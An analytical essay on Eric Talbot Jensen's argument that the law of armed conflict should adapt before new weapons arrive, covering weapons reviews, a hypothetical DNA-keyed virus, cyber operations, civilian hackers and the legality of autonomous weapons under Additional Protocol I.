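# Eric Talbot Jensen's "Ostriches, Butterflies, and Nanobots": Should the Law of War Change Before the Weapons Arrive?

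## What did Jensen argue, and why did he think the law could act first?

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, is the set of international rules on how the parties to a war may fight. It limits the weapons and tactics combatants may use and protects people who take no part in the fighting or have stopped taking part, according to *New weapons* (2001), a factsheet from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The ICRC, based in Geneva, promotes these rules and works to develop them.

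A separate body of law, *jus ad bellum*, governs whether a state may go to war. The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against one another but leaves them the right to defend themselves against an armed attack. The law of armed conflict (*jus in bello*) applies to both the aggressor and the victim once a conflict exists.

States make this law mainly by treaty and by custom. The central treaties are the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their 1977 protocols. Additional Protocol I, which contains most of the written rules on attacks, has 175 parties; the United States signed it but never ratified it. Custom usually forms more slowly. A practice becomes a customary rule when states generally follow it because they think the law obliges them to, and the rule then binds even states outside the treaty. The duty of distinction, under which fighters may direct operations only at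 military objectives and never at civilians as such, binds everyone as custom. The law also includes proportionality, which prohibits attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and the duty of precaution, which requires fighters to verify targets and take all feasible steps to spare civilians.

Eric Talbot Jensen spent twenty years in the US Army, first as a cavalry officer and then as a military lawyer, and became chief of its International Law Branch, according to his BYU Law profile, *Eric T. Jensen*. He joined Brigham Young University's law faculty in 2011 and was one of the experts who prepared the Tallinn Manual, a 2013 study of how the law applies to cyber warfare.

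### The argument

In *The Future of the Law of Armed Conflict*, Jensen (2014) challenges the common belief among lawyers in his field that their law always arrives late. He accepts that it has done so in the past. The Fourth Geneva Convention, which protects civilians, came in 1949, after the attacks on civilians in World War II. The ICRC lobbied for decades before the 1977 protocols extended protection to victims of civil wars. Jensen quotes the law professor Michael Reisman's estimate that the written law is at least a generation behind the people who keep finding new ways to fight.

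Jensen denies that the law has to stay there. Military planners try to predict new threats and prepare for them, and he sees no reason why military lawyers should not do the same. He argues that some of the coming changes are already visible. He expects change in where wars take place, who fights them and what weapons they use, and he discusses cyber operations, robots, nanotechnology, lasers and engineered viruses. His running example, borrowed from *The Atlantic*, is a virus that gives people on a campus the sniffles but kills only the president of the United States. He has little doubt that armies will turn such technologies into weapons and use them. He cites William Lynn, then US deputy defense secretary, who observed that few weapons in history have gone unused once created.

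Jensen thinks the existing rules will be enough for most future conflicts but will fail at certain points. He wants states to adapt the rules at those points before anyone uses the new weapons "with devastating effect".

Jensen had presented the same thesis at a law journal's symposium a year earlier, with a warning that he left out of the article. In *Future War, Future Law*, Jensen (2013) recalled the Lateran Council of 1139, which is traditionally said to have outlawed the crossbow among Christians, in part because it let a trained peasant kill a knight from a distance. The ban failed almost immediately. Jensen concluded that nobody can declare a developing weapon illegal and expect everyone to comply, so by early law he does not mainly mean early prohibition. The 2014 article is in slight tension with this, because it credits legal restrictions, such as the treaties on nuclear and chemical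 weapons, with most of the few cases in which states did hold back.

### The ostrich, the butterfly and lawfare

The animals in the article's title stand for two attitudes to new technology. The ostrich with its head in the sand, which Jensen knows is a myth, stands for lawyers who think the current rules are enough and that any technology that doesn't fit them must go unused. The butterfly is *Heliconius*, which evolved together with the passion vine. The vine developed toxins that kept insects from eating too much of it. The butterfly evolved to absorb the toxins and use them against its own predators, and it also fertilizes the vine, so each now depends on the other. Biologists call this a coevolutionary arms race. Jensen wants the law to relate to weapons technology as the butterfly relates to the vine.

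Jensen's ostrich image is unfair to those who say weapons must comply with the law or stay unused. That is the legal position, and the main institutions in the field keep restating it. The Council of Delegates (2024), a body of the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement, recalled in a resolution on weapons that any new weapon must be capable of lawful use and must be used only lawfully. Jensen quotes the International Court of Justice, which held in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that the established principles apply to weapons of every kind, including future ones. He takes this as a sign that the court regards the law as adaptable, but it can be read at least as naturally to mean that the old principles already cover new weapons and need no adapting.

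Jensen also thinks rigid law does harm by encouraging lawfare, "the use of law as a weapon of war". Several of his examples come from Iraq, where fighters stored weapons in protected places, sheltered behind civilians and fought out of uniform. These examples give his argument little support, because the rules those fighters broke were old and clear. The fighters gained because their enemy followed the rules, and more modern rules would not have removed that advantage. His argument is stronger for disputes between governments. A state with a new weapon and no settled rule can choose the reading of the law that suits it and accuse its rivals of illegality. Jensen notes that Chinese military writers treat "legal warfare" of roughly this sort as an ordinary instrument, and he adds that the United States, under heavy criticism for its drone strikes, faces the same temptation.

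### Signaling and the weapons review

Jensen's argument rests mainly on what he calls signaling. While a weapon is still being designed, states can learn from existing law what they will later be free to do with it. If that is right, changing the law late not only allows harm before the new rules take effect, but also leaves designers without guidance while they can still change the design.

Jensen's evidence is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. A party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare, must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The provision is barely five lines long, according to *Keeping up with conflict*, an Australian commentary on such reviews in The Strategist.

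A reviewer, normally a lawyer working for the defense ministry or one of the armed services, compares the weapon and the use its developers intend with the rules that bind their state. Some rules cover a single class of weapon, as the convention on chemical weapons does, while others are general. Protocol I, for instance, prohibits a method of combat that its user cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects the user cannot limit as the protocol requires. The words "some or all" matter because a weapon may be lawful against a warship at sea but unlawful in a crowded town. Since the duty begins at the study stage, the lawyer's opinion can reach the engineers before they settle on a design.

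The United States carries out these reviews although it is not a party to the protocol. It required them before the protocol took effect, and the Pentagon directive that Jensen cites calls for a lawyer to review every intended weapon purchase. Article 82 also requires states to have legal advisers available to commanders. Jensen treats this as a second review, at the moment of use, because an army can use a lawful weapon unlawfully.

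When no existing law clearly fits, both kinds of lawyer still have to decide, which means using judgment to extend an old rule to something its drafters never imagined. Suppose two countries each review a program that freezes an enemy's railway computers without breaking anything. One reviewer reasons that the strict rules on attacks cover only violence, and that freezing a computer is not violent, so the program is largely free of those rules. The other reasons that stopping a railway from running is an attack. Both are acting in good faith, but the two countries now build and train to different standards. Jensen calls this "uneven application" of the law's constraints.

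Jensen pointed to cyber operations as proof that this worry was justified. By an estimate he cites, some 140 countries had military cyber capabilities or were building them, while lawyers still disagreed over whether the existing law was flexible enough or states needed a new set of rules. The Tallinn experts spent three years on the question and, according to Jensen, had to "interpret or evolve" the law in places to reach usable answers.

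Signaling is much less certain to work in practice than the text of Article 36 suggests. Jensen writes as though the article bound every state that contemplates a new weapon, but it binds only the parties to the protocol, and not all of them seem to comply. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews*, described the procedures of seven European countries, the United States and New Zealand, using questionnaires answered by the national authorities. The compendium does not cover every state that reviews weapons. But SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute that published it, says that it wanted to encourage "more widespread compliance", which suggests that compliance was not general. If a state conducts no reviews, a clearer rule will not reach its weapon designers. Jensen also gives no example of a review that stopped or changed a weapon, so even for the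 United States he assumes the strength of the effect.

### Would a quick reaction be enough?

Jensen himself raises the obvious objection that perhaps the law can keep reacting to new technology, provided it reacts faster. International law depends on what states consent to and what they do, so it seems natural to let them see a technology first and then take time to consider its military uses. States developing the technology would also keep the most freedom of action, which is one reason to expect them to prefer this approach. Customary law has developed this way for as long as there have been laws of war.

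He accepts part of this and agrees that it would be good for custom to form faster. But he replies that a purely reactive policy, however fast, omits signaling. Reviewers need something to consult during research and development, and a rule that appears after a weapon's first use comes too late for them. He also cites the political scientist Stephen Peter Rosen's observation that building new weapons takes decades. This supports his argument more than he says, because if a design takes ten or twenty years, a legal response within a year of first use still comes after nearly all the decisions that mattered.

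One problem with this reply is that custom depends on practice, and states have no practice of using a weapon that does not yet exist. They could declare early what they believe the law requires, or decline to develop a weapon and explain why, but custom ordinarily cannot form before the technology exists. If the law is to change first, it will therefore have to do so mostly through new treaties or an agreed reading of existing ones, though Jensen does not draw this conclusion.

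The butterfly analogy doesn't support acting first either. In coevolution, as Jensen describes it, one species changes in response to a change in another. The butterfly adapted after the vine became toxic; it didn't prepare for a toxin the vine had yet to produce. Jensen half concedes this when he admits that the analogy "would seem to argue" for a reactive approach. He had earlier slipped anticipation into the comparison, in a parenthesis about the law responding to developments "or even" anticipating them. Since the biology only supports a law that keeps up with change, signaling is his only argument for a law that acts first.

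### Bad forecasts and unclear rules

States that legislate in advance must guess what is coming, and Jensen acknowledges that such guesses turn out badly. The article opens by quoting the lawyer Louise Doswald-Beck's warning that much of any forecast will be wrong. In the lecture, Jensen told his audience that predicting the future "is not a promising line of work". The article also cites a US commission that in 2008 expected terrorists to use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013, and notes that no such attack had materialized.

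Jensen's defense is that he needs to predict very little. He claims to see "some obvious points" at which technology will strain the law. A lawyer doesn't need to know who will write malicious software, or when, to see that a rule about violence fits it poorly. That seems right, but a forecast that shows a rule is unclear may still be far too vague to show what the better rule would be, and a treaty based on a mistaken idea of a weapon is hard to amend.

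Lawmakers have gotten around the problem by writing rules that do not depend on the details. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits biological agents and toxins that have no peaceful justification, whatever their origin, so it covers agents that no one had made when states agreed to it. Article 36 similarly imposed a duty in 1977 that covers weapons its drafters could not have described. Both provisions count against the claim that the law has "always lagged". They also suggest that early law lasts best when it is general, but the reviewer in Jensen's account cannot tell whether a broad rule applies to a strange device and so needs specific law.

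That reviewer needs an agreed answer to how an existing rule applies, which states could provide by agreeing on an interpretation, without making new law. Jensen's wording shifts between the two remedies. He writes of gaps, emerging law and rules that must evolve, which suggests new law. But when he states what signaling requires, he asks for interpretation: the international community should study future weapons now and "provide guidance on the application" of the law to them.

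One can believe that existing principles cover a weapon and still want a new rule that spells out what they require. The ICRC, for example, maintains that humanitarian law already applies to every means and method of warfare, including those that use artificial intelligence. Yet in a position paper, the ICRC (2026) urged states to adopt new binding prohibitions and restrictions on autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. One reason it gave is that the user of such a weapon cannot know in advance exactly whom or what it will strike, or when. Justifying a new rule this way requires an argument about the particular weapon, and a general appeal to signaling is not enough.

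### What he asks for

Jensen writes in his conclusion that "Now is the time to act" and that the international community should recognize the gaps in the current law and look for solutions before they are needed. Elsewhere he describes the article as the beginning of a discussion. He names subjects that need work, including the meaning of "attack", the status of civilians who unknowingly carry a weapon, and the marking of weapons so that a victim can identify the attacker. For most of these, he poses questions without drafting a rule. He does not say whether the solutions should be a treaty, an expert manual or declarations by individual states, who should convene the work, or which subject should come first.

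Jensen also leaves open whether the law should evolve by restricting new weapons more tightly or by loosening rules that hinder an army, and he offers no test for deciding. He leans toward more protection on attacks, and worries that operations short of violence could lawfully target civilians. He leans the other way on wars against groups scattered across many countries. If the law would prevent the United States from using force as it currently does, he writes, "a reinterpretation of the LOAC [law of armed conflict] will be necessary". In the lecture, he goes further and suggests that where states suffer devastating attacks they cannot trace, even "individualized distinction" may give way to the need to prevent serious harm to society.

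## Which rules did he expect new weapons to strain?

Jensen groups his examples under places, actors, and means and methods. Under places, he argues that the law assumes a battlefield with boundaries, while fighting will spread to the seabed, underground, into orbit and across computer networks. This strains the law of neutrality. A neutral country must prevent attacks on either side from its territory, and if it fails, the state under attack may stop them itself. Jensen imagines private hackers in eighty neutral countries striking one state at the same moment, with a force that only governments used to have. The victim would have no time to find out whether each government was willing to stop the hackers, and under the current doctrine it would probably end up declaring those countries hostile. Under actors, he expects more people to fall somewhere between soldier and civilian. Tens of thousands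 of people might forward online appeals for a rebel group, and he asks whether the rebels' enemy could then target those people. Means are weapons, and methods are ways of using them. One method he fears is the latent attack, planted long before it takes effect. The United States could hide code in the F-16 fighters it sells to stop them from engaging American aircraft, and Jensen thinks it might be irresponsible not to do so.

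Jensen asks for "review and revision" of the law of neutrality but doesn't draft new rules. A 1907 convention allows neutral states to leave their telegraph and telephone cables open to the warring parties. The Tallinn experts could not agree on how that provision applies to cyber operations, which may send malware through a neutral country's network.

### The student and the virus

Most of the article's detailed legal questions come from one story, which Andrew Hessel, Marc Goodman and Steven Kotler published in *The Atlantic* in 2012. An anonymous web personality called Cap'n Capsid runs a competition to deliver a virus, without telling the competitors that it is keyed to the president's DNA. A Harvard student named Samantha swallows it and comes down with what looks like flu. She infects her friends, and none of them becomes seriously ill. But the president is due to speak on campus that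 week, and in his cells the virus would set off a disease that destroys memory and then kills. The story takes place in 2016, and its authors conceded that this date might be a stretch, according to Scientific American's *Are Delta-FosB, or 5-HTT the Obama Genes?*

Jensen's questions about the conduct of war arise only under two assumptions. The United States must be in an armed conflict, because otherwise Cap'n Capsid is a murderer under criminal law. The president, who commands the armed forces, must also be a lawful military target, as Jensen takes him to be. The questions then concern everyone else who catches the virus.

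### Is giving someone a cold an attack?

Article 49 of Additional Protocol I defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Many rules that protect civilians apply only to attacks. According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which hosted his online lecture in 2013, Jensen described attacks as actions that cause "heat, blast, and fragmentation". Swallowing a pill or catching a cold causes none of these, so Jensen thinks current law may permit an army to infect the students.

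Jensen considers the objection that Article 51 also protects civilians against "dangers arising from military operations", and that Article 57 requires "constant care" to spare them during such operations, which include much more than attacks. He replies that neither phrase is clearly defined and that flu-like symptoms may not count as a danger. But he gives little weight to Article 48, which requires the parties to direct their "operations", not just their attacks, only against military objectives. Rodenhäuser (2026), in *Civilian hackers in war*, relies on that article to argue that the law does not leave anyone free to target civilian objects, even through operations that fall short of attacks. An operation to give a whole city colds would be hard to justify under Article 48, however "violence" is defined.

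The virus case has a simpler answer. Releasing poison gas over a trench is plainly an attack because it kills people, even without a blast, and the virus also kills. If the whole operation is a single act of violence against the president, the students' colds are incidental effects that the commander has to take into account. Jensen finds a gap only because he judges each infection separately. His less dramatic examples are harder to answer. He imagines a gene that makes soldiers allergic to pollen, and a nanobot, a microscopic robot, that enters someone's body only to collect data. Neither kills anyone, and it is unclear whether either counts as an attack.

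Jensen wants more protection here, and says that "more detail is necessary", but he offers no new definition of attack.

Judging the infections separately also makes it hard to say when the attack happens. It could be when Cap'n Capsid sends the virus, when Samantha swallows it, or when she infects her friends. It could also be when a carrier first comes near the president, when he catches the virus, or when it starts to work on him. If the virus resembles a mine, Jensen reasons, the attack occurs only when the virus starts to work on the president. The attack then harms only him, so the commander has no civilian harm to weigh. Jensen rejects this result as contrary to the law's purpose, but does not say which moment he would choose.

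The choice probably matters less than he suggests. The duties of proportionality and precaution fall on those who plan an attack and decide to launch it, and they must act on the harm they expect. Soldiers who lay a mine have to consider who might step on it. Likewise, a planner who expects thousands of infections on the way to the target has to consider them, regardless of when the attack formally begins.

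### Is the virus indiscriminate?

Article 51(4) of the protocol bans weapons that nobody can aim at a specific military objective or whose effects the user cannot limit. It also bans attacks that the attacker does not aim at such an objective. These weapons and attacks are likely to strike military objectives and civilians without distinction.

Jensen sees a good argument on each side. The lethal part of the virus targets one man, which makes it more precise than any bomb, but the virus infects everyone it reaches. A critic could say that it strikes civilians without distinction, and a defender could reply that merely using or inconveniencing them is not a "strike".

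He finds the same problem in Stuxnet, the malware built to sabotage Iran's nuclear processing equipment. It infected about 100,000 computers, including more than 10,000 in Indonesia and more than 5,000 in India, although its damage was tightly confined. For bystanders, the main burden was updating their antivirus software. Recent guidance is still ambiguous on this point. The Red Cross's rules for civilian hackers, which Rodenhäuser reproduces, forbid tools that spread automatically "and damage" military and civilian objects indiscriminately. That wording does not seem to cover a program that spreads everywhere but damages only its target.

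A real virus would be easier to condemn than the one in the story, which is assumed to stay mild. Viruses mutate as they spread, ordinary flu kills frail people, and nobody can recall a virus after releasing it, so an attacker would struggle to show that he could limit its effects. Jensen says that an evolved law would protect victims better, but he doesn't propose new wording for Article 51(4).

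### Could anyone lawfully shoot the student?

Civilians keep their protection from attack unless they take a direct part in hostilities, and they lose it only for as long as they do so. The ICRC has issued guidance on what this means, written by the lawyer Nils Melzer, which does not bind states. A civilian's act must meet three criteria:

- **Threshold of harm:** the act must be likely to damage one side's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects from direct attack.
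- **Direct causation:** the act must cause that harm directly, or be an integral part of a coordinated military operation that does.
- **Belligerent nexus:** the purpose of the act must be to cause the harm in support of one party to the conflict.

Killing the commander in chief easily passes the threshold of harm. Direct causation is arguable. Samantha only carries the virus, and one of her friends may be the one who gives it to the president, but the operation cannot work without carriers. The belligerent nexus is missing because she does not know she is helping anyone's war effort. Jensen agrees that she is probably not a lawful target. The guidance deals with a very similar case, a driver who unknowingly transports a remote-controlled bomb, and treats the driver as protected.

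Jensen finds that answer unsatisfying. He asks whether her innocence makes it any less vital to stop her, and suggests that defenders might "target" the virus, which would amount to targeting her. If carrying the virus counted as taking part, she might remain a target for life. If it counted only once she planned to meet the president, her enemies would have to keep watching her and everyone she had infected. He concludes that such weapons require "a reconsideration of the rules on direct participation", but does not say what the new rule should be.

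The most obvious change to the rule would allow soldiers to kill a sick student who has done nothing wrong, but the scenario does not show that they need to. The president's staff could cancel the speech, or doctors could isolate the student. The existing rule clearly forbids killing her, even if defenders would find that inconvenient.

### Sneezes and catastrophes

Proportionality restrains the virus less the better it works, because the only civilian harms that count are death, injury and property damage. If a cold is only an inconvenience, there is nothing to weigh against the military advantage. Even if each cold counts as an injury, a commander could plausibly argue that several thousand colds are not excessive compared with the advantage of killing the enemy's commander in chief.

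The article barely discusses a harder case, a weapon with a small chance of causing disaster. According to GCRI, participants at the 2013 lecture discussed an extremely precise weapon that might cause a global catastrophe through misuse or accident. GCRI concludes that proportionality does not allow for such risks.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is one chance in 10,000 that the virus mutates and kills ten million people. The protocol refers to harm that "may be expected". If a commander reads "expected" as "likely", he leaves the ten million deaths out of his calculation, because the mutation almost certainly won't happen. If he multiplies the deaths by their probability, he has to weigh 1,000 deaths. The text doesn't settle which reading is correct, so this gap is more serious than the one about sneezing. In the article, Jensen suggests no change to the rule.

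### Copies and labels

A bomb normally destroys itself when it goes off, but malware or a virus can leave the enemy with a copy to study. Jensen compares this to landing a stealth aircraft at an Iraqi airport and inviting Saddam Hussein's scientists to examine it. Hackers had released decrypted Stuxnet code by 2011.

States generally understand the "feasible" precautions required by Article 57 as those that are practicable in the circumstances. Jensen imagines a commander who releases a swarm of tiny robots carrying a toxin that kills only people who have had a military vaccine. A geneticist might alter the toxin so that it kills millions. Jensen asks whether the commander must consider this risk before attacking, but does not answer.

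If attackers had a general duty to count deaths caused by someone else's copy of their malware, it would be hard to justify using almost any new malware. Whoever chose to make and use the copy would be responsible for those deaths. A narrower duty, such as designing malware to erase itself after use, fits the existing word "feasible" quite well, and lawyers could check for it when they review the weapon.

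Jensen comes closest to making a proposal when he discusses marking. Under the traditional rules, fighters must wear a distinctive sign recognizable from a distance and carry their arms openly. He doubts that this helps the victim of malware launched from an office in Maryland, who will never see whether the sender wore a uniform. He suggests that marking the malware itself might be more useful. He notes that US cruise missiles already bear a flag, although hardly anyone will see it in flight. He calls the marking rules "ripe" for change and writes that the law "will need to provide some way for the victim to identify the attacker". He does not say what the mark would look like or who would check it.

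The idea of marking weapons has an obvious weakness, which Jensen partly admits when he says that anonymity is vital to many of these weapons. A state that wants to hide its role will not mark its malware, and if the president's doctors could tell the virus from flu, the attack would probably fail. A mark might help the victim identify the attacker, but it would not protect nearby civilians as a uniform does, by distinguishing them from fighters.

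### Don't the bans on biological weapons already cover this?

The most direct reply to the scenario is that the weapon is already illegal. The 1925 Geneva Protocol bans bacteriological methods of warfare, and the Biological Weapons Convention bars its parties from even developing such weapons. In a footnote, Jensen quotes Louise Doswald-Beck's view that the law already prohibits genetic weapons, and answers that "this position is not universally accepted". He adds that these treaties do not bind non-state actors and would not deter terrorists.

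The first half of that answer is weak, because Jensen names nobody who disagrees with Doswald-Beck and a virus is clearly a biological agent. A state that has joined the convention is forbidden to make the virus at all, so there is no need to decide whether the students' colds are an attack.

His point about non-state actors is stronger, since Cap'n Capsid may well be one. The law of armed conflict may have an advantage over disarmament treaties here, because some of its rules bind private individuals directly. Rodenhäuser points out that tribunals since Nuremberg have convicted civilians of war crimes. But a terrorist who ignores a ban on biological weapons is unlikely to obey a better definition of "attack". The scenario is more useful as a model for non-biological weapons with the same structure, such as malware or a purely mechanical nanobot.

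### What has happened to these rules?

Jensen expected malware to be the test case for later weapons. In *Resolving Cyber Issues Sets the State for Future Weapons*, a post for the legal site Just Security, he argued that how lawyers resolved cyber questions would influence how the law handled nanobots and viruses coded to one person's DNA.

The main question, whether an operation that stops a computer system from functioning but breaks nothing is an attack, remains unresolved. Most of the Tallinn experts thought it might be, but states are divided. Biggio and Kastelic (2026), in *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, counted 36 states that had published positions on international law in cyberspace by the end of 2025. Of these, 32 discussed the law of armed conflict. Some limit "attack" to operations that cause physical harm,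 others include loss of functionality, and some want further study. CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)*, an entry in an online guide from the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Tallinn, lists Denmark, Israel and Peru as using the narrower definition, and France, Germany, Japan and New Zealand among those using the broader one. The ICRC also uses the broader definition.

Governments now disagree in the same way as the two imagined reviewers of the railway program, and the answer determines whether they must weigh the harm to civilians. Israel's official statement, published on the UN institute's Cyber Policy Portal, maintains that only attacks are subject to the targeting rules on distinction, precautions and proportionality. A UN working group that met from 2021 to 2025 did not settle the matter, and its final report only acknowledged that more states had given an opinion.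 The question came up again at a 2026 conference on cyber conflict, and the Lieber Institute's *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age* describes it as the most persistent unresolved question.

Civilian hackers have become much more common, as Jensen predicted. The IT Army of Ukraine calls itself a "worldwide" community that tries to cripple the economies of aggressors, which is close to his picture of hackers striking one state from many neutral countries. The Russian group Killnet has reportedly disrupted hospital websites in Ukraine and allied countries. Rodenhäuser, a legal adviser at the ICRC, writes that civilian involvement has reached "unprecedented dimensions". He warns that hackers who take a direct part in hostilities risk attack "by cyber operation, bullet or missile", and that their computers may become military objectives. He also argues that states must ensure hackers on their territory respect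 the law. The ICRC's rules for hackers, which ban any cyber operation against medical facilities, only restate existing obligations in plain language.

The Red Cross is working on a digital emblem that would mark a hospital's computers rather than an attacker's malware, almost the reverse of Jensen's idea about marking. The emblem is a cryptographic signature that identifies a system as protected, as a red cross does on an ambulance. The ICRC showed a prototype on July 9, 2026, according to Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace*. D'Cunha and Vignati, two ICRC advisers, explain that attackers must be able to check for the emblem without revealing themselves. This approach avoids the main problem with marking weapons, since a hospital has good reason to identify itself, but it works only if attackers choose to respect the emblem.

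The emblem is years from full use. Engineers began work on internet standards for it in July 2025, and testing will take several more years. States will then have to amend an annex to Additional Protocol I or negotiate a new protocol. They made a similar change in the 1970s, when they added a flashing blue light for medical aircraft because nobody could see a painted cross at night. The new emblem would likewise not change the underlying protection of hospitals.

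Drones and malware are now everyday weapons. Jensen also wrote about nanobots, viruses keyed to one person's DNA, and underground weapons that he expected to set off earthquakes and tsunamis, but there is no public record of an army using any of these. His evidence in several pages on nanotechnology was mostly about research spending and what the technology might one day do. The Pentagon had spent more than $1.2 billion on it between 2001 and 2006. He wrote that research was "booming", but the figures he gave, a rise from about $38 million to $90 million between 2006 and 2010, were for studies of nanotechnology's environmental, health and safety effects.

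## Does the law require a human to decide on an attack?

Jensen gave autonomous weapons only a few pages of the 2014 article. He covered them mainly in his discussion of actors, because "the more autonomous they become, the more like 'actors' they appear". Unlike a rifle, a machine that selects its own targets seems to do what only soldiers did before.

Critics of these weapons often describe them the same way. Heller (2023), a professor of international law in Copenhagen who defends such weapons, objects in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that they never decide anything. He argues that they carry out targeting rules that people programmed, so whenever one kills, a person has already decided what kinds of people or objects it would attack. If he is right, a human always decides, and the legal question is how far in advance and in how general terms that person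 may do so.

Jensen borrowed three terms from Human Rights Watch to describe how much control people keep over a robot. With a human in the loop, the robot strikes only on a person's command. With a human on the loop, it can strike by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With a human out of the loop, it needs no human input. Jensen doubted that keeping a human in the loop was as reassuring as it sounds. He thought it unclear what the phrase meant in practice or whether it would reduce targeting mistakes, and an enemy can attack the communication link between robot and operator.

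The roboticist Ronald Arkin had hypothesized that robots could "perform better than humans" in war even without full moral reasoning. Jensen agreed that a robot without human emotions or a life to protect might be less likely to hit the wrong target. But if a robot killed somebody unlawfully, he did not know who should answer for it. The possibilities he listed were the machine, its designer, its programmer, the soldier who set it up and the commander who approved its use.

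### Two documents from November 2012

Jensen was responding to two documents that appeared within a week of each other. One was a Pentagon directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the department has since revised. It required designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It did not define an appropriate level or require a person to approve each target. It also did not apply to mines or autonomous cyber systems.

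The Pentagon's reasons were largely practical, as it worried about unintended attacks and about outsiders seizing control of a weapon. Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, quotes the safeguards it ordered, including controls that trained operators could readily understand, clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and protection against tampering. At the time, the United States had no plans for lethal autonomous weapons, except for supervised systems to defend vehicles and bases.

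The other document was *Losing Humanity*, in which Human Rights Watch called for a treaty to ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. The report argued that these weapons could not tell soldiers from civilians, especially where fighters wear no uniform, because doing so often requires judging a person's intentions. It gave the example of a frightened mother running after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier could recognize her fear and their game, while a machine might detect only one person running toward it and two armed individuals.

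Human Rights Watch also valued compassion as a check on killing civilians, because soldiers may refuse a dictator's order to fire on a crowd, while robots would not. It also did not trust an operator's power to override the machine, since the operator might have half a second to act and few operators would challenge a decision they thought the machine could make better.

Michael Schmitt, who edited the Tallinn Manual, replied that Human Rights Watch had confused an unlawful weapon with the unlawful use of a lawful one. The Scud missiles that Iraq fired in 1991 were too inaccurate to use against cities, but Iraq could lawfully have fired them at troops in open desert. Schmitt argued that even a machine that cannot tell civilians from soldiers would be lawful to use against tanks in a remote desert, or from warships on the high seas far from shipping routes.

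That is correct about existing law, but Human Rights Watch was asking for a new treaty. States have banned weapons with some lawful uses before, such as antipersonnel mines. Schmitt's main argument against a treaty was that it was premature. He wrote that no such weapons had "even left the drawing board" and that a ban would give up machines that might spare civilians. His first point is out of date. According to Heller, armed forces had by 2023 used weapons with a fully autonomous mode for offensive purposes in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh.

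Human Rights Watch wanted to change the law before the weapons arrive, as Jensen recommends. But Jensen thought states were unlikely to agree to a ban, and said only that the law would have to evolve.

### Does disagreement mean there is no rule?

Jensen (2020) answered the question he had left open six years earlier. In *The (Erroneous) Requirement for Human Judgment (and Error)*, he examined the views of scholars, campaigners and especially governments, many of which had stated their positions in talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. He found no consensus on whether a human must select and engage targets, and concluded that the law does not currently require it.

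Governments disagreed. Greece and Germany held that the law requires some human control over the choice of targets. Britain replied that direct human involvement in every detailed action might be neither practical nor desirable, and that control could come from safeguards throughout a weapon's development and use. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, said in 2019 that the treaties' aims are distinction, proportionality and precautions, not human control "as such", which is at most a useful means to those ends. Another American official, Karl Chang, doubted that anyone could determine what level of control the law requires, according to Miller (2021), in *Command Responsibility*.

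This disagreement is good evidence that no new customary rule has formed, because custom needs general acceptance. It is weaker evidence about what an existing treaty requires. Disagreement among the parties to Additional Protocol I about what Article 57 means does not show that the more permissive reading is right. To infer permission from disagreement, one has to presume that states may do whatever no agreed rule forbids.

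Jensen's conclusion also fits poorly with his 2014 article, where he treated unsettled law as a reason for states to give weapon designers guidance in advance. By 2020 he treated it as a reason to continue research and development.

### Jensen's reading of Article 57

Jensen makes a better case in his other article of that year, *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020), because he examines the treaty text there. He argues that Article 57 prescribes an analysis but does not say that a human mind must carry it out. He thinks the legal standard should be the "best application possible", whether or not a person achieves it.

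The duty of "constant care" in paragraph 1 applies even when there is no attack. A self-driving supply truck must therefore avoid running people over, and a pilotless aircraft must not crash into houses when it loses contact with its operator. Jensen treats these as requirements for the design and use of the machine.

Paragraph 2 sets out the precautions in attack and assigns most of them to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The Swiss delegation complained during the negotiations that this wording might burden junior officers with duties that belonged to their superiors. Jensen reads the phrase to include commanders at every level and even the people who develop and review a weapon. He borrows an example from the researcher Merel Ekelhof, in which an F-16 pilot bombs a target through bad weather. The pilot never sees the target and makes no legal assessment of it, but relies on the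 briefing and the aircraft's computer.

The example shows that the person who releases the bomb need not judge the target, but it doesn't show that nobody has to. A targeting team that included a lawyer had reviewed that target before the pilot took off. When an autonomous weapon finds its own target, there may have been no such review.

Those who plan or decide on an attack must do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is a military objective. Jensen accepts that machines at the time could not exercise humanlike judgment, but he finds no legal obligation that would prevent a machine from verifying a target if it could do so well enough. Those planning or deciding on the attack must also choose weapons and tactics that minimize harm to civilians. In his view, this duty applies regardless of the technology, to swords and robots alike.

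Lawyers usually judge proportionality by asking what a "reasonable military commander" would have concluded. The legal scholar Masahiro Kurosaki argues that this standard grew out of history and could adapt to machines. Jensen agrees with Kurosaki that the law does not prohibit a machine from weighing civilian harm against military advantage, provided it can do so adequately.

Paragraph 2 also requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Nobody can recall an artillery shell, so the duty ends in practice when the gun fires. Jensen is stricter with autonomous weapons. He says they must be able to call off an attack based on outside information or their own. This matters for a weapon such as Israel's Harpy NG, which can circle for up to nine hours looking for enemy radar. He does not discuss paragraph 2's duty to give civilians advance warning where circumstances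 permit.

Finally, when several targets offer a similar military advantage, paragraph 3 requires the attacker to choose the one likely to endanger civilians least. Jensen concedes that this choice "inherently requires judgment", but he thinks the paragraph favors autonomous systems because they can watch longer than a tired soldier and compare more information.

Jensen consistently argues that a machine may make the decision if it can apply the relevant rule. He relies on weapons reviews to establish whether it can, including repeat reviews of systems that learn in the field. His position therefore depends heavily on a procedure that, as he admits, states do not always strictly follow.

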